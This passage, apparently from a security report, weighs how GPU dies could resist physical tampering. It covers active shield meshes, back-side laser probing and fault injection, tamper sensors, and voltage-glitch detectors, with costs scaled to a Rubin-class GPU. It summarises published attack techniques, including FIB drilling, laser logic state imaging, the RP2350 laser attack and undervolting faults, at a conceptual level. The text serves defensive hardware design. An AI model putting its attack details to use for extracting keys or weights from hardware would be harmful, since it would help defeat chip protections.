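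A spacing of 1 µm would be too coarse for a GPU. A digital mesh is only certain to detect a wire that is completely severed. If the wires and gaps are each 0.5 µm wide, a hole almost 1.5 µm across could be centred on a gap and cut partway into the wires on both sides without being detected. To guarantee detecting a 0.8 µm hole, the mesh would need a spacing of about 0.5 µm.

Drilling at an angle makes the attack even easier. Shi, Wang and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Analysis on Vulnerability of Active Shields to Tilted Microprobing Attacks*, modelled the hole as a cone and calculated the widest shield wire it could sever at each angle. Tilting the beam across the wires reduces that width, while tilting it along them increases it. They propose adding a second mesh at right angles to the first, so that a tilt that helps the attacker get through one layer makes the other harder to get through.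 A second layer with wires parallel to the first, offset to cover the gaps, helps against vertical drilling but not reliably against tilted drilling.

These results come from geometry and simulation rather than attacks on working chips, but they agree with each other. Wang and colleagues (2019) also found that crossed layers inside the wiring stack performed best of the common shield structures. Two crossed layers at half-micrometre spacing would need about 3.4 kilometres of wire to cover a GPU die.

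### Lines, logic and power at GPU scale

The simplest case is a single layer of lines spaced 1 µm apart. A die of 26 by 33 mm needs about 26,000 lines, each 33 mm long. That is 41 times as many lines as Ngo and colleagues used, and each is 51 times as long.

The logic grows with the number of lines rather than the area they cover. Multiplying 19,394 µm² by 41 gives 0.8 mm² of logic on the old 65-nanometre process, or 0.1% of the die, and it would take far less on a 3-nanometre process. If the designer filled the die with about 2,060 copies of the small 0.42 mm² shield, the logic would take 40 mm² on the old process. However, small shields with short lines respond faster and locate damage more precisely.

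Power estimates scaled from the published figures differ by a factor of nearly 7,000. Scaling the 7.01 milliwatts by area gives about 29 watts for two dies. Thales' *Active Shield*, a commercial design also at 65 nanometres, needs 5 microwatts to protect 2 mm², which scales by area to about 4 milliwatts for two dies.

Most of the gap probably comes from how often the bits change. A wire uses energy mainly when it switches, so a shield that runs continuously at a high clock rate uses far more than one that checks occasionally. Thales gives no switching rate, and it lets customers choose the mesh density, so its example may also have fewer wires.

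The table gives the power that the wires alone would need on two dies. The figures are for random bits, a 1-volt supply and a typical capacitance of 0.2 picofarads per millimetre. The last column gives the time after which an attacker who cuts one line and guesses its bits has a one-in-a-million chance of still being undetected.

| Exchanges per second | Power for the wires of two dies | Time for 20 exchanges |
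|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 26 W | 0.07 µs |
| 1 million | 0.09 W | 20 µs |
| 50,000 | 4 mW | 0.4 ms |
| 1,000 | 0.09 mW | 20 ms |

Even the slowest rate in the table would be fast enough to catch a cut. FIB work takes minutes or hours, and the attacker normally does it in a vacuum chamber with the chip switched off. A GPU has no battery to run the mesh during that time, so the mesh must pass a check at start-up before the root of trust uses any key. The check should then repeat at unpredictable times, because otherwise an attacker could reconnect the lines for the test and disconnect them afterwards.

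A slow mesh also needs less cipher hardware. The largest version of SIMON produces 128 bits in 72 rounds. Running one round per clock cycle at 1 gigahertz, a single copy could produce fresh bits for all 26,000 lines about 70,000 times a second. The die would need one copy for the sender and one for the receiver, plus a storage cell at each end of every line.

Power therefore does not rule out a full-die mesh. The fast version's 29 watts would add 1.6% to the power draw of a Rubin package running at 1,800 watts, and a slow version would add almost nothing.

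### Repeaters and interference

The delay along a plain wire grows with the square of its length. A copper line half a micrometre wide and 33 mm long would take about 4 nanoseconds to carry a signal change, not counting the delay of the circuit driving it. That delay is too long for 300 million exchanges a second, which allow only 3.3 nanoseconds each, but negligible at one million a second.

Chip designers speed up long wires with repeaters, small amplifiers placed along the way. Repeaters are made of transistors, which sit below the wiring, so each one would force the shield line down through the whole wiring stack and back up. With a repeater every 1.5 mm, the mesh would need more than half a million of these detours, each taking up space in every layer it crossed. Running the mesh slowly avoids the detours because it removes the need for repeaters.

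The mesh can also slow down the circuit it protects. Two wires that run close together act as a capacitor, and if they switch in opposite directions at once, both take longer to settle. Wires in adjacent layers usually run at right angles to limit this effect, but a signal wire 1 mm long would still pass under 1,000 shield lines. The effects of random bits on those lines would mostly cancel out, but the designer has to choose a clock speed that is safe in the worst case, when many lines switch against the signal together. A slow mesh could reduce the delay by switching its lines gradually and in small groups.

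### Competition for the top metal

The top layers of a GPU already spread the supply current across the die and hold the pads for the solder bumps that connect it to the interposer. These bumps are typically spaced 40 µm apart, centre to centre, so an 800 mm² die would have about 500,000 of them. If each pad is 25 µm wide, the gap between neighbouring pads is only 15 µm, and 25 out of every 40 straight shield lines would run into a pad.

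Moving the mesh down a layer would let it pass under the pads, but it would still have a gap wherever current or data passes through to the circuit below. An attacker could drill through a power pad, since losing one of several hundred thousand bumps would hardly affect the chip. The power wiring covers much of the die, but it can't replace a mesh because an attacker could cut some of it without consequence, as with ST's ground wires.

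Taking metal from the power grid would also raise the grid's resistance. If the mesh took a fifth of the power metal in one layer, that layer's resistance would rise by a quarter. At 1,000 amperes, every extra microohm in the supply path lowers the voltage by 1 millivolt and turns 1 watt into heat.

The designer could add layers for the mesh instead. Wang and colleagues (2017) note that manufacturing cost rises with the number of layers, and that a mesh lower in the stack blocks signals between the layers above and below it. A fault in any of the 26,000 lines could also make the die unsellable unless the design tolerates broken lines.

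A separate mesh on each die would leave the gap between the dies uncovered. The link between Blackwell's two compute dies leaves one die through its bumps, crosses wiring in the interposer and enters the other. The wires to the memory stacks take a similar path. Covering these connections would require another mesh inside the interposer, with its own senders and receivers. The dies would also need an authenticated way to share an alarm, so that an attacker who sets off one mesh cannot cut a wire between the dies to stop the other from erasing its keys.

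### Using ordinary wiring as the shield

Commercial meshes often cover only the parts of a chip that hold secrets, so a larger chip can have a mesh without covering the whole die. Secure-IC's *Active Shield IP* places its mesh over the sensitive parts of a circuit. Microchip's *Security Mesh* describes a mesh over regions of the company's PolarFire programmable chips, such as the key storage and the configuration memory.

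In *iPROBE*, Gao, Rahman and colleagues describe a cheaper approach that builds the shield from wires the circuit already needs instead of adding dedicated ones. Their software identifies the wires that carry secrets and groups the associated gates into a compact rectangle. It then looks for other wires to route over them. A suitable wire switches often, is 0 about as often as 1, is hard for an outsider to control, and has enough spare time that a longer route will not slow the chip. A copy of each shield signal travels through another layer, and a comparator checks that the two agree. The method can also add a second set of shield wires below the secrets to hinder probing from the back of the chip.

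Gao and colleagues tested this on four small encryption circuits of about 7,000 to 19,000 gates. Shielding both sides had an overhead of less than 1% in timing, less than 2% in area and up to 8% in power, and it used 9–19% more wiring. Those percentages apply only to the protected circuits, so the overhead for a whole GPU would be negligible. *A Physical Design Flow against Front-side Probing Attacks by Internal Shielding* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier version that protected only the front. It reduced the exposed area of the critical wires by 90% and took up 5% more area.

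The exposed area is where an attacker can drill to a sensitive wire without completely cutting a shield wire. It fell to zero on the front side for FIBs with low aspect ratios but grew again as the assumed FIB improved. The team also made a 65-nanometre test chip and drilled towards six wires in both a protected and an unprotected encryption circuit. On the protected circuit, the holes hit shield wires. This is encouraging, but the FIB had an aspect ratio of only about 2.3, and the team judged the result from images and did not show the alarm going off on a running chip. Gao and Forte (2022) add that the method covers only vertical drilling, and they propose crossed shield wires to protect against tilted beams.

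*A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure* (Eslami, Johara and colleagues, 2025) reduces the overhead further, using software that moves sensitive wires into lower layers and widens the ordinary wires above them. On twelve benchmark circuits, the combined score for power, speed and area worsened by at most 0.64%. On a layout with 64 small processors, only one of which needed protection, power rose by 0.2%. The method makes probing harder, but the twelve benchmarks' exposure scores were still 59–95% of the original, and there is no comparator to detect an attack, so it does not stop someone who persists.

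These methods cover the few sensitive wires with unimportant ones, so they depend on most wires being unimportant, as they are around a key store. In a GPU's arithmetic units and caches, a large share of the wires carry model weights or customer data, so few unimportant wires would be available to cover them. Internal shielding is therefore a reasonable option for the security processors but not for the compute cores.

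### A mesh on the face that is already covered

A GPU die is mounted face down, so an attacker who wanted to drill through its front side would first have to separate it from the interposer, breaking the connections that power it. To read live signals, the attacker would then have to build new connections. Anyone is unlikely to do that for a whole die, which draws 1,000 amperes, but a well-equipped laboratory might manage to power only the small block that holds the keys. A front-side mesh over that block would make this attack harder.

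Even a perfect front-side mesh, with 26,000 lines on each die, would protect the rest of the die only against attacks through the front. Attacking through the back is easier because the chip can keep its power and data connections. Gao and colleagues warn in *iPROBE* that flip-chip packages let attackers avoid front-side shields this way. In their tests, a circuit with only a front-side shield had barely any protection from behind.

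## How could a GPU protect its exposed back side?

An attacker who removes a GPU's cold plate and lid can watch or disturb the running circuit through the bare silicon, bypassing the 15 to 20 layers of wiring on the front. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) explains that failure analysts (engineers who work out why chips malfunction) moved to the back side for the same reason, and attackers now use their laser microscopes. Mosavirik and Tajik add in *BackMon* that many of these attacks used to require polishing the silicon. With longer wavelengths and better light detectors, the attacker often only has to detach the heat sink.

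### Why infrared light passes through silicon

Silicon absorbs a photon only if the photon carries enough energy to free an electron. Visible light has enough energy, so silicon absorbs it within a few micrometres of the surface. Photons carry less energy at longer wavelengths, and near-infrared light with wavelengths above about 1.1 micrometres has too little to be absorbed, so it passes through.

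An attacker can cause errors in a GPU by shining a 1.064 µm laser through the back of the die. Silicon absorbs this light only weakly, so nearly half of what enters a die 0.8 mm thick reaches the transistors, where it frees enough electrons to upset them. An attacker who wants to read a circuit without disturbing it can use 1.3 µm light, which frees almost no electrons. A sensor that works by collecting freed electrons can therefore detect the 1.064 µm laser but is likely to miss the 1.3 µm light.

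### Reading a circuit with light

Optical probing uses a laser's reflection to detect changes in a transistor's voltage. The voltage changes the number of free charges in the transistor, which slightly changes how the silicon there absorbs and bends light. An attacker can hold the beam on one transistor and record its signal over many repetitions, or scan the beam across an area and map everything that switches at a chosen frequency. According to *LaserEscape* (2024), an attack of this kind can take only days, even for someone who knows little about the chip.

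Both methods need a signal that keeps changing, but laser logic state imaging reads bits that stay still, as *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2025) explains. The attacker stops the circuit's clock and adds a small ripple to the supply voltage. The ripple shows up in the reflection from transistors that are on but not from those that are off, and the pattern within a memory cell shows whether it holds a 0 or a 1. Splitting a key into random shares does not help, because one image can capture many registers and reveal all the shares at once.

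*Trojan Awakener* (2021) cites an experiment that read registers this way on a 60-nanometre FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can reconfigure. Mitard and colleagues did the same on a 28-nanometre flip-chip FPGA, which they froze by rapidly lowering its supply voltage.

Rubin's 3-nanometre circuits are much smaller. With 1.3 µm light and the best lens Mitard and colleagues list, an attacker cannot distinguish features much less than 1 µm apart. A memory cell on a 3-nanometre process takes up about 0.02 µm², so a spot 1 µm wide covers about 40 cells. A solid immersion lens, which touches the silicon, can narrow the spot to about 0.2 µm, which covers one or two cells. The registers that hold a key during use are several times larger than memory cells, so small features protect keys less well than they protect the caches.

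The connections between dies are also exposed. *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024) found that the transistors driving interposer wires are easier to probe than a chip's internal circuits. On a GPU, some of these drivers carry unencrypted weights to and from memory. Still, optical probing is much better suited to stealing a short key than 50 gigabytes of weights, because a laser measures one point at a time and needs the same signal repeated many times. Eight stacks of the memory Rubin uses have about 16,000 data wires.

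### The laser attack on the RP2350

In laser fault injection, a short pulse frees electrons inside a transistor, and the resulting current can flip a stored bit or make a processor skip an instruction. In 2024 the computer maker Raspberry Pi received a working attack of this kind through a public contest that offered $10,000, later $20,000, for extracting a secret from its new RP2350 microcontroller. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes four winning entries, all of which needed physical access to the chip.

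The RP2350 runs only firmware with a valid signature, and its glitch detectors halt it when they sense a disturbance in the supply voltage. One entrant, Kévin Courdesses, ground away part of the package to expose the back of the die. He fired a laser pulse just after the chip loaded his unsigned firmware and just before it computed the hash, the digital fingerprint that the signature covers. The fault made the chip hash different data that had a valid signature, so the chip accepted his firmware.

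The laser pulse did not trigger the glitch detectors, which measure voltage at particular places on the die. Hextree, a security firm, similarly avoided them by using a small coil to produce a local electromagnetic pulse. *Security through Transparency*, a later research paper on the contest, describes both attacks among five that broke the chip's secure boot. Raspberry Pi has since revised the chip to fix the flaw that the laser attack exploited. The company also lowered its estimate of the cost of laser fault injection, because Courdesses had built his own equipment on a limited budget.

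On a GPU, the attacker would not have to grind through the package, but finding the security processor on an 800 mm² die would be harder. An infrared camera can narrow the search by recording the faint light that working transistors emit.

### Sensors that collect freed charge

The light sensor in a card chip is usually a photodiode, a junction that produces a current when light frees electrons in it. On a flip-chip GPU, it would not reliably detect an opened package, because the silicon above it absorbs visible light. Under LED lamps, which emit almost no infrared, the sensor would detect no light until an attacker thinned the die or turned on a laser.

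A photodiode can still detect the laser. The patent *Detector Scheme for Detecting Laser Voltage Probing Attacks* describes clusters of photodiodes spread among the circuits they protect. An attacker could lower the laser power to try to stay below the detection threshold, but according to the patent, the attack time rises with the square of the reduction. At a tenth of the power, a ten-minute measurement would take about 17 hours. By then, the microscope would have drifted out of focus and the heated parts would have expanded. This protection works only at wavelengths that the photodiodes absorb, so the designer would have to test the photodiodes at 1.3 µm.

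Bulk-current sensors work on a similar principle but do not need a separate photodiode. A laser pulse that upsets a transistor also sends an abnormal current into the bulk, the silicon beneath it. Matsuda, Fujii and colleagues built a sensor for this current and placed copies across an encryption circuit, with 100% detection coverage. Each sensor occupies 286 F², where F is the smallest feature size of the process, or roughly the area of two memory cells. When a sensor detects an attack, an eraser circuit immediately stops the chip from releasing the faulty output, which an attacker could otherwise use to work out the key.

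Matsuda and colleagues designed the sensor to detect faults. It would probably miss optical probing at 1.3 µm, because light at that wavelength produces hardly any bulk current. A designer would also have to measure how much charge a laser pulse sends into the bulk beneath Rubin's transistors, which are thin upright fins.

Heat also makes both kinds of sensor less reliable. The current through an unlit photodiode roughly doubles with every 10 °C, so it rises about 32-fold on a die that warms by 50 °C. A fixed alarm threshold has to be above the unlit reading at the die's highest temperature, which leaves the sensor least sensitive when the die is cold. An attacker running one small block of the GPU at low power would keep the die cold.

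### Sensors that notice a laser's heat

A laser that frees few electrons still warms the spot it hits, which changes how quickly the logic gates there switch. LaserEscape uses this effect to detect optical probing on a 28-nanometre FPGA. Each sensor needs only one lookup table, the FPGA's basic logic cell, and takes 2.56 µs per reading. When a sensor detects a laser, the FPGA rearranges its circuits to move the secret out of the beam. A GPU's circuits are fixed, so it would have to erase the secret or stop using it.

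The sensor's readings are stable only while the surrounding temperature and the chip's workload stay the same, and on a GPU both change. When an 800 mm² die goes from idle to 1,000 watts, the silicon warms by about 1 °C per millisecond until heat starts flowing into the lid, and small hot spots warm faster. A sudden droop in the supply voltage also changes the speed of the gates. Comparing neighbouring sensors would help distinguish a droop, which affects a wide area, from a laser, which affects a small one, but a busy group of arithmetic units can also heat a small area.

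The GPU could keep updating each sensor's normal reading, since a millisecond contains about 390 of these measurement windows. But an attacker could then raise the laser power slowly enough for the sensor to accept it as normal. The attacker could also freeze the chip, which would stop any sensor that depends on a working clock.

Another experiment casts doubt on delay sensors even in steady conditions. The study of chiplet-based systems tested sensors that can detect a probe touching an interposer wire. Even at full power, the laser changed the delay by less than a picosecond, too little for the sensors to work as a defence. A sensor therefore has to be close to the heated transistors and built to detect very small changes.

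In *Laser Voltage Probing Attack Detection via Leakage Shift Monitoring Without Dedicated Sensors*, Alioto, Zhang and colleagues (2025) detect laser probing by monitoring the chip's leakage, the small current that flows through transistors even when they are off, for the change a laser causes. On a 28-nanometre test chip, readings under attack differed from normal ones by well over six standard deviations. The extra power use was insignificant, and the performance loss was on the order of a percentage point. The method added 4.35% to the area, which the team calls 13.3 times better than the best earlier design, so that design must have added about 58%.

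At 4.35% of the protected area, covering both compute dies would take about 70 mm² of silicon, while covering only a 5 mm² block that holds the keys would take 0.2 mm². Leakage also depends strongly on temperature, so hot spots remain a problem. The key block could be placed in a cooler part of the die, away from the arithmetic units, where the readings would be steadier.

### How many sensors a GPU would need

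The areas that the sensors cover have to overlap to leave no gaps. In the most efficient arrangement, a honeycomb pattern, each sensor with a sensing radius of *r* accounts for about 2.6*r*² of the die. The number of sensors needed is therefore the die area divided by 2.6*r*², so halving the radius quadruples the number.

LaserEscape doesn't give a coverage radius, so the table shows a range. The last column is the average time each sensor must run between false alarms for a whole Rubin package to have only one in six years.

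| Radius covered | Sensors for 1,600 mm² | Sensors for a 5 mm² key-holding block | Time between false alarms per sensor (whole package) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µm | 6.2 million | 19,000 | 37 million years |
| 50 µm | 250,000 | 770 | 1.5 million years |
| 100 µm | 62,000 | 190 | 370,000 years |
| 200 µm | 15,000 | 48 | 92,000 years |
| 500 µm | 2,500 | 8 | 15,000 years |

If each sensor and its readout circuit took 100 µm², 62,000 of them would occupy 6.2 mm², or 0.4% of the silicon, so area is not the main obstacle.

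False alarms are the harder problem. If the threshold were exactly six standard deviations from the normal reading, random noise would cross it about once in a billion readings. A sensor that took a reading every 2.56 µs would raise a false alarm about every 43 minutes, and 62,000 sensors would together raise 24 a second. The GPU could wait for ten high readings in a row, which would take about 26 µs, because optical probing takes much longer than that. This would filter out random noise, but a hot spot that lasted for hundreds of readings would still cause a false alarm. The GPU would also miss a fault-injection pulse, which lasts less than a microsecond.

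### Covering the back side

An opaque layer on the back side would block the laser rather than detecting it. The layer gives little protection on its own because, as Mosavirik and Tajik point out, an attacker can simply remove it. The chip therefore also needs a way to check that the layer is still there.

Miki, Nagata and colleagues (2020), in *Si-Backside Protection Circuits Against Physical Security Attacks on Flip-Chip Devices*, used a copper wire for both jobs. They thinned a 130-nanometre test chip to 40 µm and buried the wire in its back, running to and fro across the whole 4 by 3 mm area. The wire is 15 µm wide and 10 µm thick, with 10 µm gaps. Metal plugs through the silicon connect it to a detector on the front, which passes a tiny current through the wire. When the team cut the wire with a green laser, the current stopped and the detector immediately raised an alarm.

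The detector takes up 300 µm², or 0.0025% of the chip. It needs power to work, so it detects a cut made while the chip is off when the chip next starts. Miki and colleagues propose placing a second wire at a higher voltage between parts of the first, so that an attacker's imprecise attempt to bridge those parts touches both wires and sets off the alarm. The copper also reduces side-channel leakage. The team measured a clear key-dependent signal with a needle on the back of an unprotected chip, and a signal about 400 times weaker with the needle on the copper.

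Miki and colleagues found that an infrared laser had no effect when aimed at the copper but still disturbed the silicon when aimed at the gaps, which make up 40% of the surface. A designer can place the few registers that hold keys under the copper, but a GPU's arithmetic units and caches fill most of the die and would lie partly under gaps. A tilted beam might also reach under the edges of the copper. Light entering silicon from air can travel at up to about 17° from the vertical. Over the remaining 30 µm of silicon, that angle would carry it about 9 µm sideways, past the middle of a 15 µm wide wire. The team reports no test of a tilted beam.

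The wire would scale well electrically. An 800 mm² die would need 32 metres of it, with a resistance of about 3,700 ohms. At the prototype's current of less than 150 nanoamperes, the voltage drop along it would be about half a millivolt. But a single break would set off the alarm, so the wire would have to survive years of heating and cooling.

Thinning the die is more difficult, but it is necessary because the metal plugs have to cross the whole die, and plugs that narrow are not practical through 0.8 mm of silicon. Manufacturers already thin memory dies to a few tens of micrometres for stacking, but a 26 by 33 mm compute die is larger and more likely to warp. Thin silicon also spreads heat sideways less well, so hot spots get hotter. The copper wire conducts heat better than silicon, but the liquid metal under the GPU's lid would short-circuit it unless an insulating film separated them.

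The film has to be very thin because the die's heat must pass through it to reach the cooler. A die running at 1,000 watts gives off about 1.25 watts per square millimetre. A glass film 1 µm thick would make the die about 1 °C hotter, while 10 µm of ordinary plastic would add more than 60 °C. The same limit applies to any coating between the silicon and the cooler.

Some researchers check the coating with light instead of a wire. The chip's transistors emit faint infrared light, and the chip measures how much the coating reflects back. The coating has to reflect light differently at different angles so that a plain metal mirror cannot replace it. This method needs no plugs through the die, but the GPU's lid or liquid metal must not change the reflection as the cooling system heats up or ages.

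*Nanopyramid* (Shen, Asadizanjani and colleagues, 2020) proposes structures that scramble reflected laser light so that an attacker cannot interpret it. These would raise no false alarms, which is an advantage on a GPU. However, the only evidence is from simulation, and scrambling the reflection does not stop incoming laser light from causing faults.

### Detecting an opened package

A GPU could also be designed to detect the removal of its cooler or packaging before an attacker turns on a laser. Its temperature sensors can already detect a missing cold plate at full power, because the die would overheat in a fraction of a second. An attacker can avoid this by running the GPU at low power. To counter this, the GPU could briefly load its arithmetic units at start-up and measure how quickly it warms and cools. However, failure-analysis laboratories have transparent diamond windows that carry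 heat away while a laser shines through, and one of these might imitate the missing cooler.

Hasan and ElKabbash (2026), in *Goos-Hänchen-Shift Photonic Sensor*, raise a similar concern about thermal and electrical package sensors and propose an optical one that should be harder to fool. A small laser inside the package sends a beam into a thin layer at an angle, and the beam reflects off the layer's outer surface. The reflected beam moves sideways by 5.3 nanometres for every nanometre of material removed. In simulation, the sensor could detect the loss of about 28 nanometres. It also responded to drilling, although a narrow hole had to be deeper to be detected. The predicted readings hardly changed with temperature.

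The sensor is a poor fit for the top of a GPU die. It depends on the beam reflecting off a boundary with air, but on a GPU that surface touches liquid metal or a lid. The design also needs room for a laser and detectors. It could perhaps protect the edges of the package, where little heat escapes, but an attacker who lifted the lid would come in from above instead.

Mosavirik and Tajik's BackMon uses a chip's power delivery network to detect removal of the cooler. The chip draws current at different frequencies and measures how much its supply voltage changes, which gives the network's impedance (its opposition to a changing current). Removing the cooler changes this impedance by altering the temperature and electromagnetic surroundings of the circuit board. On an FPGA, this method needs no extra hardware.

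Mosavirik and Tajik tested a 16-nanometre AMD chip with a fan, heat sink and heat spreader. They took 110 measurements at each stage and repeated the experiment at four temperatures from −5 to 45 °C. At 25 °C, the averages of two sets of measurements from the untouched device differed by at most 2.12 milliohms. Turning off the fan, removing it, and removing the metal parts all produced clearly larger differences. The contrast weakened as the temperature rose, and GPUs usually run hotter than 45 °C. They expect the method to detect thinning of the silicon too, but had no polishing machine to test this.

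A GPU's impedance is much lower. If a 500-ampere change in current must move the supply voltage by no more than 50 millivolts, the impedance has to be about 0.1 milliohm. Two readings of the untouched AMD chip differed by 2.12 milliohms, about 20 times as much. A GPU could compensate by switching far more current, since 10 amperes would move its supply voltage by a millivolt. But its other circuits would have to be idle, because a scan takes seconds and other activity disturbs the voltage. That would be practical at start-up, before the root of trust uses any keys, but not during a training run.

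Routine maintenance would also change the reading. Mosavirik and Tajik argue that an attacker could not reattach a heat sink exactly as it was. A technician replacing a leaking cold plate couldn't either, so the GPU's owner would need a secure way to record a new normal reading after each repair. Otherwise, maintenance crews would destroy the keys, as happened when crews changed the batteries in early HSMs.

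*ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) uses impedance to check neighbouring dies and the interposer. The researchers tested it on an AMD FPGA with three programmable dies and high-bandwidth memory, placing 32 pairs of sensors and switchable loads on one die. When they increased the number of interposer wires in use between two dies from 129 to 133, the sensors detected the difference over 1,000 measurements. The sensors also detected a small malicious circuit in an encryption block on the neighbouring die.

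This could help cover the gap that separate meshes leave between a GPU's two compute dies. However, Monfared and colleagues imitated tampering by reconfiguring the FPGA. Opening the package or attaching a probe, which they did not try, might have a smaller or different effect. Three ordinary programs on the neighbouring die also gave distinguishable signatures, so a GPU would have to put both dies in a known state before checking for tampering.

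### What changes when power comes from the back

Chip makers are starting to use back-side power delivery, which puts the power wiring and signal wiring on opposite sides of the transistors and leaves more room for signals on the front. The manufacturer builds the transistors and signal wiring, bonds a blank supporting wafer over them, grinds away nearly all the silicon behind the transistors and puts the power wiring there. The solder bumps also move to the power side. In the finished package, the power wiring faces down towards the interposer and the signal wiring faces up towards the cooler, under the supporting silicon.

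Infrared light still passes through the supporting silicon, but the full stack of signal wiring lies between that silicon and the transistors, so neither side of the chip gives an unobstructed view of them. Electronics360 reports that engineers debugging such chips are turning to alternatives to optical methods, including acoustic microscopes and X-rays. These engineers have the full design and the manufacturer's help, so their shift suggests that the metal also hinders optical attacks. This evidence is indirect, and a direct test would have to try optical probing and fault injection on a chip that holds a secret.

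The new wiring could also lead attackers to use other methods. Electronics360 says that design teams are adding test access points, power regions that external pins can switch, and scan chains, which let an engineer see a circuit's internal state. If a manufacturer leaves these features insecure, an attacker may not need a laser. In the RP2350 contest, Aedan Cullen briefly cut the power to the memory that stores the chip's security settings. The chip restarted with its debugging port enabled, which made the secret easy to read out.

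Rubin's N3P process puts both power and signal wiring on the front, so the back of each Rubin die is still bare silicon. TSMC's first process with back-side power is A16. Press reports in 2025 linked it to Feynman, the GPU generation NVIDIA has scheduled for 2028.

An active shield mesh would make more sense on a chip like that than on Rubin. The top signal layers would lie between the cooler and the transistors, on the side an attacker can reach most easily, and the mesh would no longer have to compete with the power grid or work around half a million solder bumps. Heat would be a bigger problem because it would have to pass through the signal wiring and the bonded wafer to reach the cooler. With so little silicon around the transistors to spread the heat, hot spots would also be more intense. This would make it harder for sensors that rely on delay or leakage to distinguish a laser from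 normal operation.

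## Could glitch detectors tell an attack from a GPU's own voltage noise?

A voltage glitch and a GPU's own droop are both brief falls in supply voltage, so a detector that measures only voltage cannot reliably distinguish them. A better detector checks whether the logic still has enough time to finish each operation. Intel announced one in 2022 for a small security processor, but applying the same idea across a whole GPU die is much harder.

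### How a glitch causes a timing error

A clock divides a chip's work into steps. At each tick, storage cells called flip-flops take in new values, and the logic gates between them start computing the next ones. Askeland, Nikova and Nikov, in *Who Watches the Watchers*, give the condition for this to work, which simplifies to:

T_clock > T_logic + T_setup

T_clock is the time between ticks, T_logic is the delay along the slowest path through the gates, and T_setup is the short time a result must be steady before the next tick.

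An attacker can break this condition by making a tick come early or by lowering the supply voltage, which slows the gates. A gate's delay is roughly proportional to V/(V − V_T)², where V is the supply voltage and V_T is the voltage at which its transistors switch on. If V_T is 0.3 volts, lowering V from 1.0 to 0.9 volts makes the gates about 22% slower, and lowering it to 0.8 volts makes them 57% slower.

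When a result arrives late, the flip-flop stores a wrong value, often zero. Nemiroff and Tokunaga, in *Tunable Replica Circuit for Fault-Injection Detection*, give the example of a processor that reads a "do nothing" instruction where the program has a jump. Raising the voltage can have the same effect. According to *SoK* (2025), an introduction to fault injection, a positive pulse makes the supply voltage oscillate, and the fault happens when the voltage drops below its normal level.

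Attackers usually cause voltage glitches with a crowbar circuit, a transistor that briefly shorts the supply line to ground. Buhren and Krachenfels note that an attacker can also send commands to the voltage regulators if their control interface is unprotected.

A crowbar would have difficulty glitching a GPU's main supply. *Exploration of LLM Workload Reliability based on di/dt Effects and Voltage Droops* (Jiang, Garrigus and colleagues, 2026) models an NVIDIA A100 GPU with on-die capacitance of 1 to 3.8 microfarads. Lowering the voltage across 2 microfarads by 0.3 volts in 4 nanoseconds would require drawing 150 amperes, plus whatever current the regulators are supplying. The package wiring also resists such rapid changes in current. A glitch applied at the circuit board would therefore be smoothed out by the time it reached the die, with a duration closer to that of a natural droop. A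 security processor with its own small supply line would be easier to glitch.

### The main kinds of detector

An analogue level detector compares the supply voltage with a fixed reference. Many microcontrollers have a simple version, called a brown-out detector, that resets the chip when the voltage falls too low. *MID-062*, an entry in the catalogue of defences kept by the US research organisation MITRE, warns that attackers can bypass brown-out detectors with carefully tuned glitches.

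A slope detector responds to how fast the voltage changes. *A 54µW Design-Agnostic Clock, Voltage, and EM-Pulse Fault-Injection Attack Detection* (Ray, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes one built on a 65-nanometre test chip and tested on glitches 100 to 300 millivolts deep and 0.4 to 8 nanoseconds long. The detector raised an alarm within 0.9 nanoseconds and also detected electromagnetic pulses. It takes up 1,500 µm² and uses 1.27 microwatts, so a hundred copies would take up 0.15 mm² and use about 0.13 milliwatts. But the test chip's supply was far quieter than a GPU's, because its encryption circuit used 216 microwatts at 10 megahertz and a GPU die draws more than four million times as much.

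Other detectors measure voltage through its effect on gate delay. A ring oscillator is a loop of gates that switches continuously, and its frequency falls when the voltage drops. *Programmable RO (PRO)* (2021) describes 36 of them spread over an FPGA. The frequency fell further in the oscillators nearest a group of high-power circuits, so the readings can help locate a disturbance.

Ring oscillators are poor at catching short glitches because the chip has to count their cycles over time. At 200 megahertz, an oscillator completes about 200 cycles in a microsecond. A 4-nanosecond glitch that slows the oscillator by 20% reduces that count by less than a fifth of a cycle.

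A time-to-digital converter is faster. It sends a signal down a chain of gates and records how many gates the signal passes in a short, fixed interval, so it can produce a new reading every clock cycle. *GUARD*, a 28-nanometre detector for clock and voltage glitches, uses two of these converters.

Delay-based detectors can also catch an attack in which every setting appears normal. In *Lightning*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2021) used software commands to change the voltage and clock frequency of three ordinary NVIDIA GPUs. Combining a low voltage with a high frequency could cause errors even though both were within their permitted ranges. The attack reduced the accuracy of small image-recognition models by 64.5% on average, but they did not use it to extract keys. A voltage detector that accepted the whole permitted range would miss this attack, but a delay-based detector running from the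 same clock could detect that the gates were too slow.

### Intel's tunable replica circuit

Intel first developed its tunable replica circuit to monitor droop, temperature and ageing. Nemiroff and Tokunaga say the company chose it over analogue detectors because it was proven, small, easy to move to new manufacturing processes and able to detect several kinds of attack. It works as follows:

1. At each clock tick, a "launch" flip-flop reverses its output.
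2. The change travels along two paths, one short and one through an adjustable chain of gates.
3. A comparison gate outputs 1 if the ends of the two paths differ.
4. At the next tick, a "capture" flip-flop stores the comparison.

At normal voltage, the change reaches the end of both paths in time and the comparison gives 0. During a glitch, the change arrives late on the slow path, so the comparison gives 1 and the circuit raises an alarm. An early clock tick has the same effect.

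The length of the slow path determines the voltage at which the detector trips. Intel picks one trip voltage for each product, based on the voltage at which its circuits start to fail at a given clock frequency. Individual chips vary, so each needs its own delay setting to trip at that voltage. Intel's engineers used early chips to measure how the setting changes with voltage. On the production line, a tester finds each chip's setting at normal voltage, applies a fixed correction and burns the result into fuses.

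The first calibration missed some glitches. When the engineers repeated the tests with different delay settings, raising the delay code from 84 to 92 widened the range of glitches the circuit detected, but going to 96 brought no meaningful further benefit. They had also set the trip voltage too low, so they raised it, calibrated new chips and tested again. This time the circuit detected attacks at every glitch length and raised no false alarms. Intel then adopted this calibration for all its 12th-generation Core processors.

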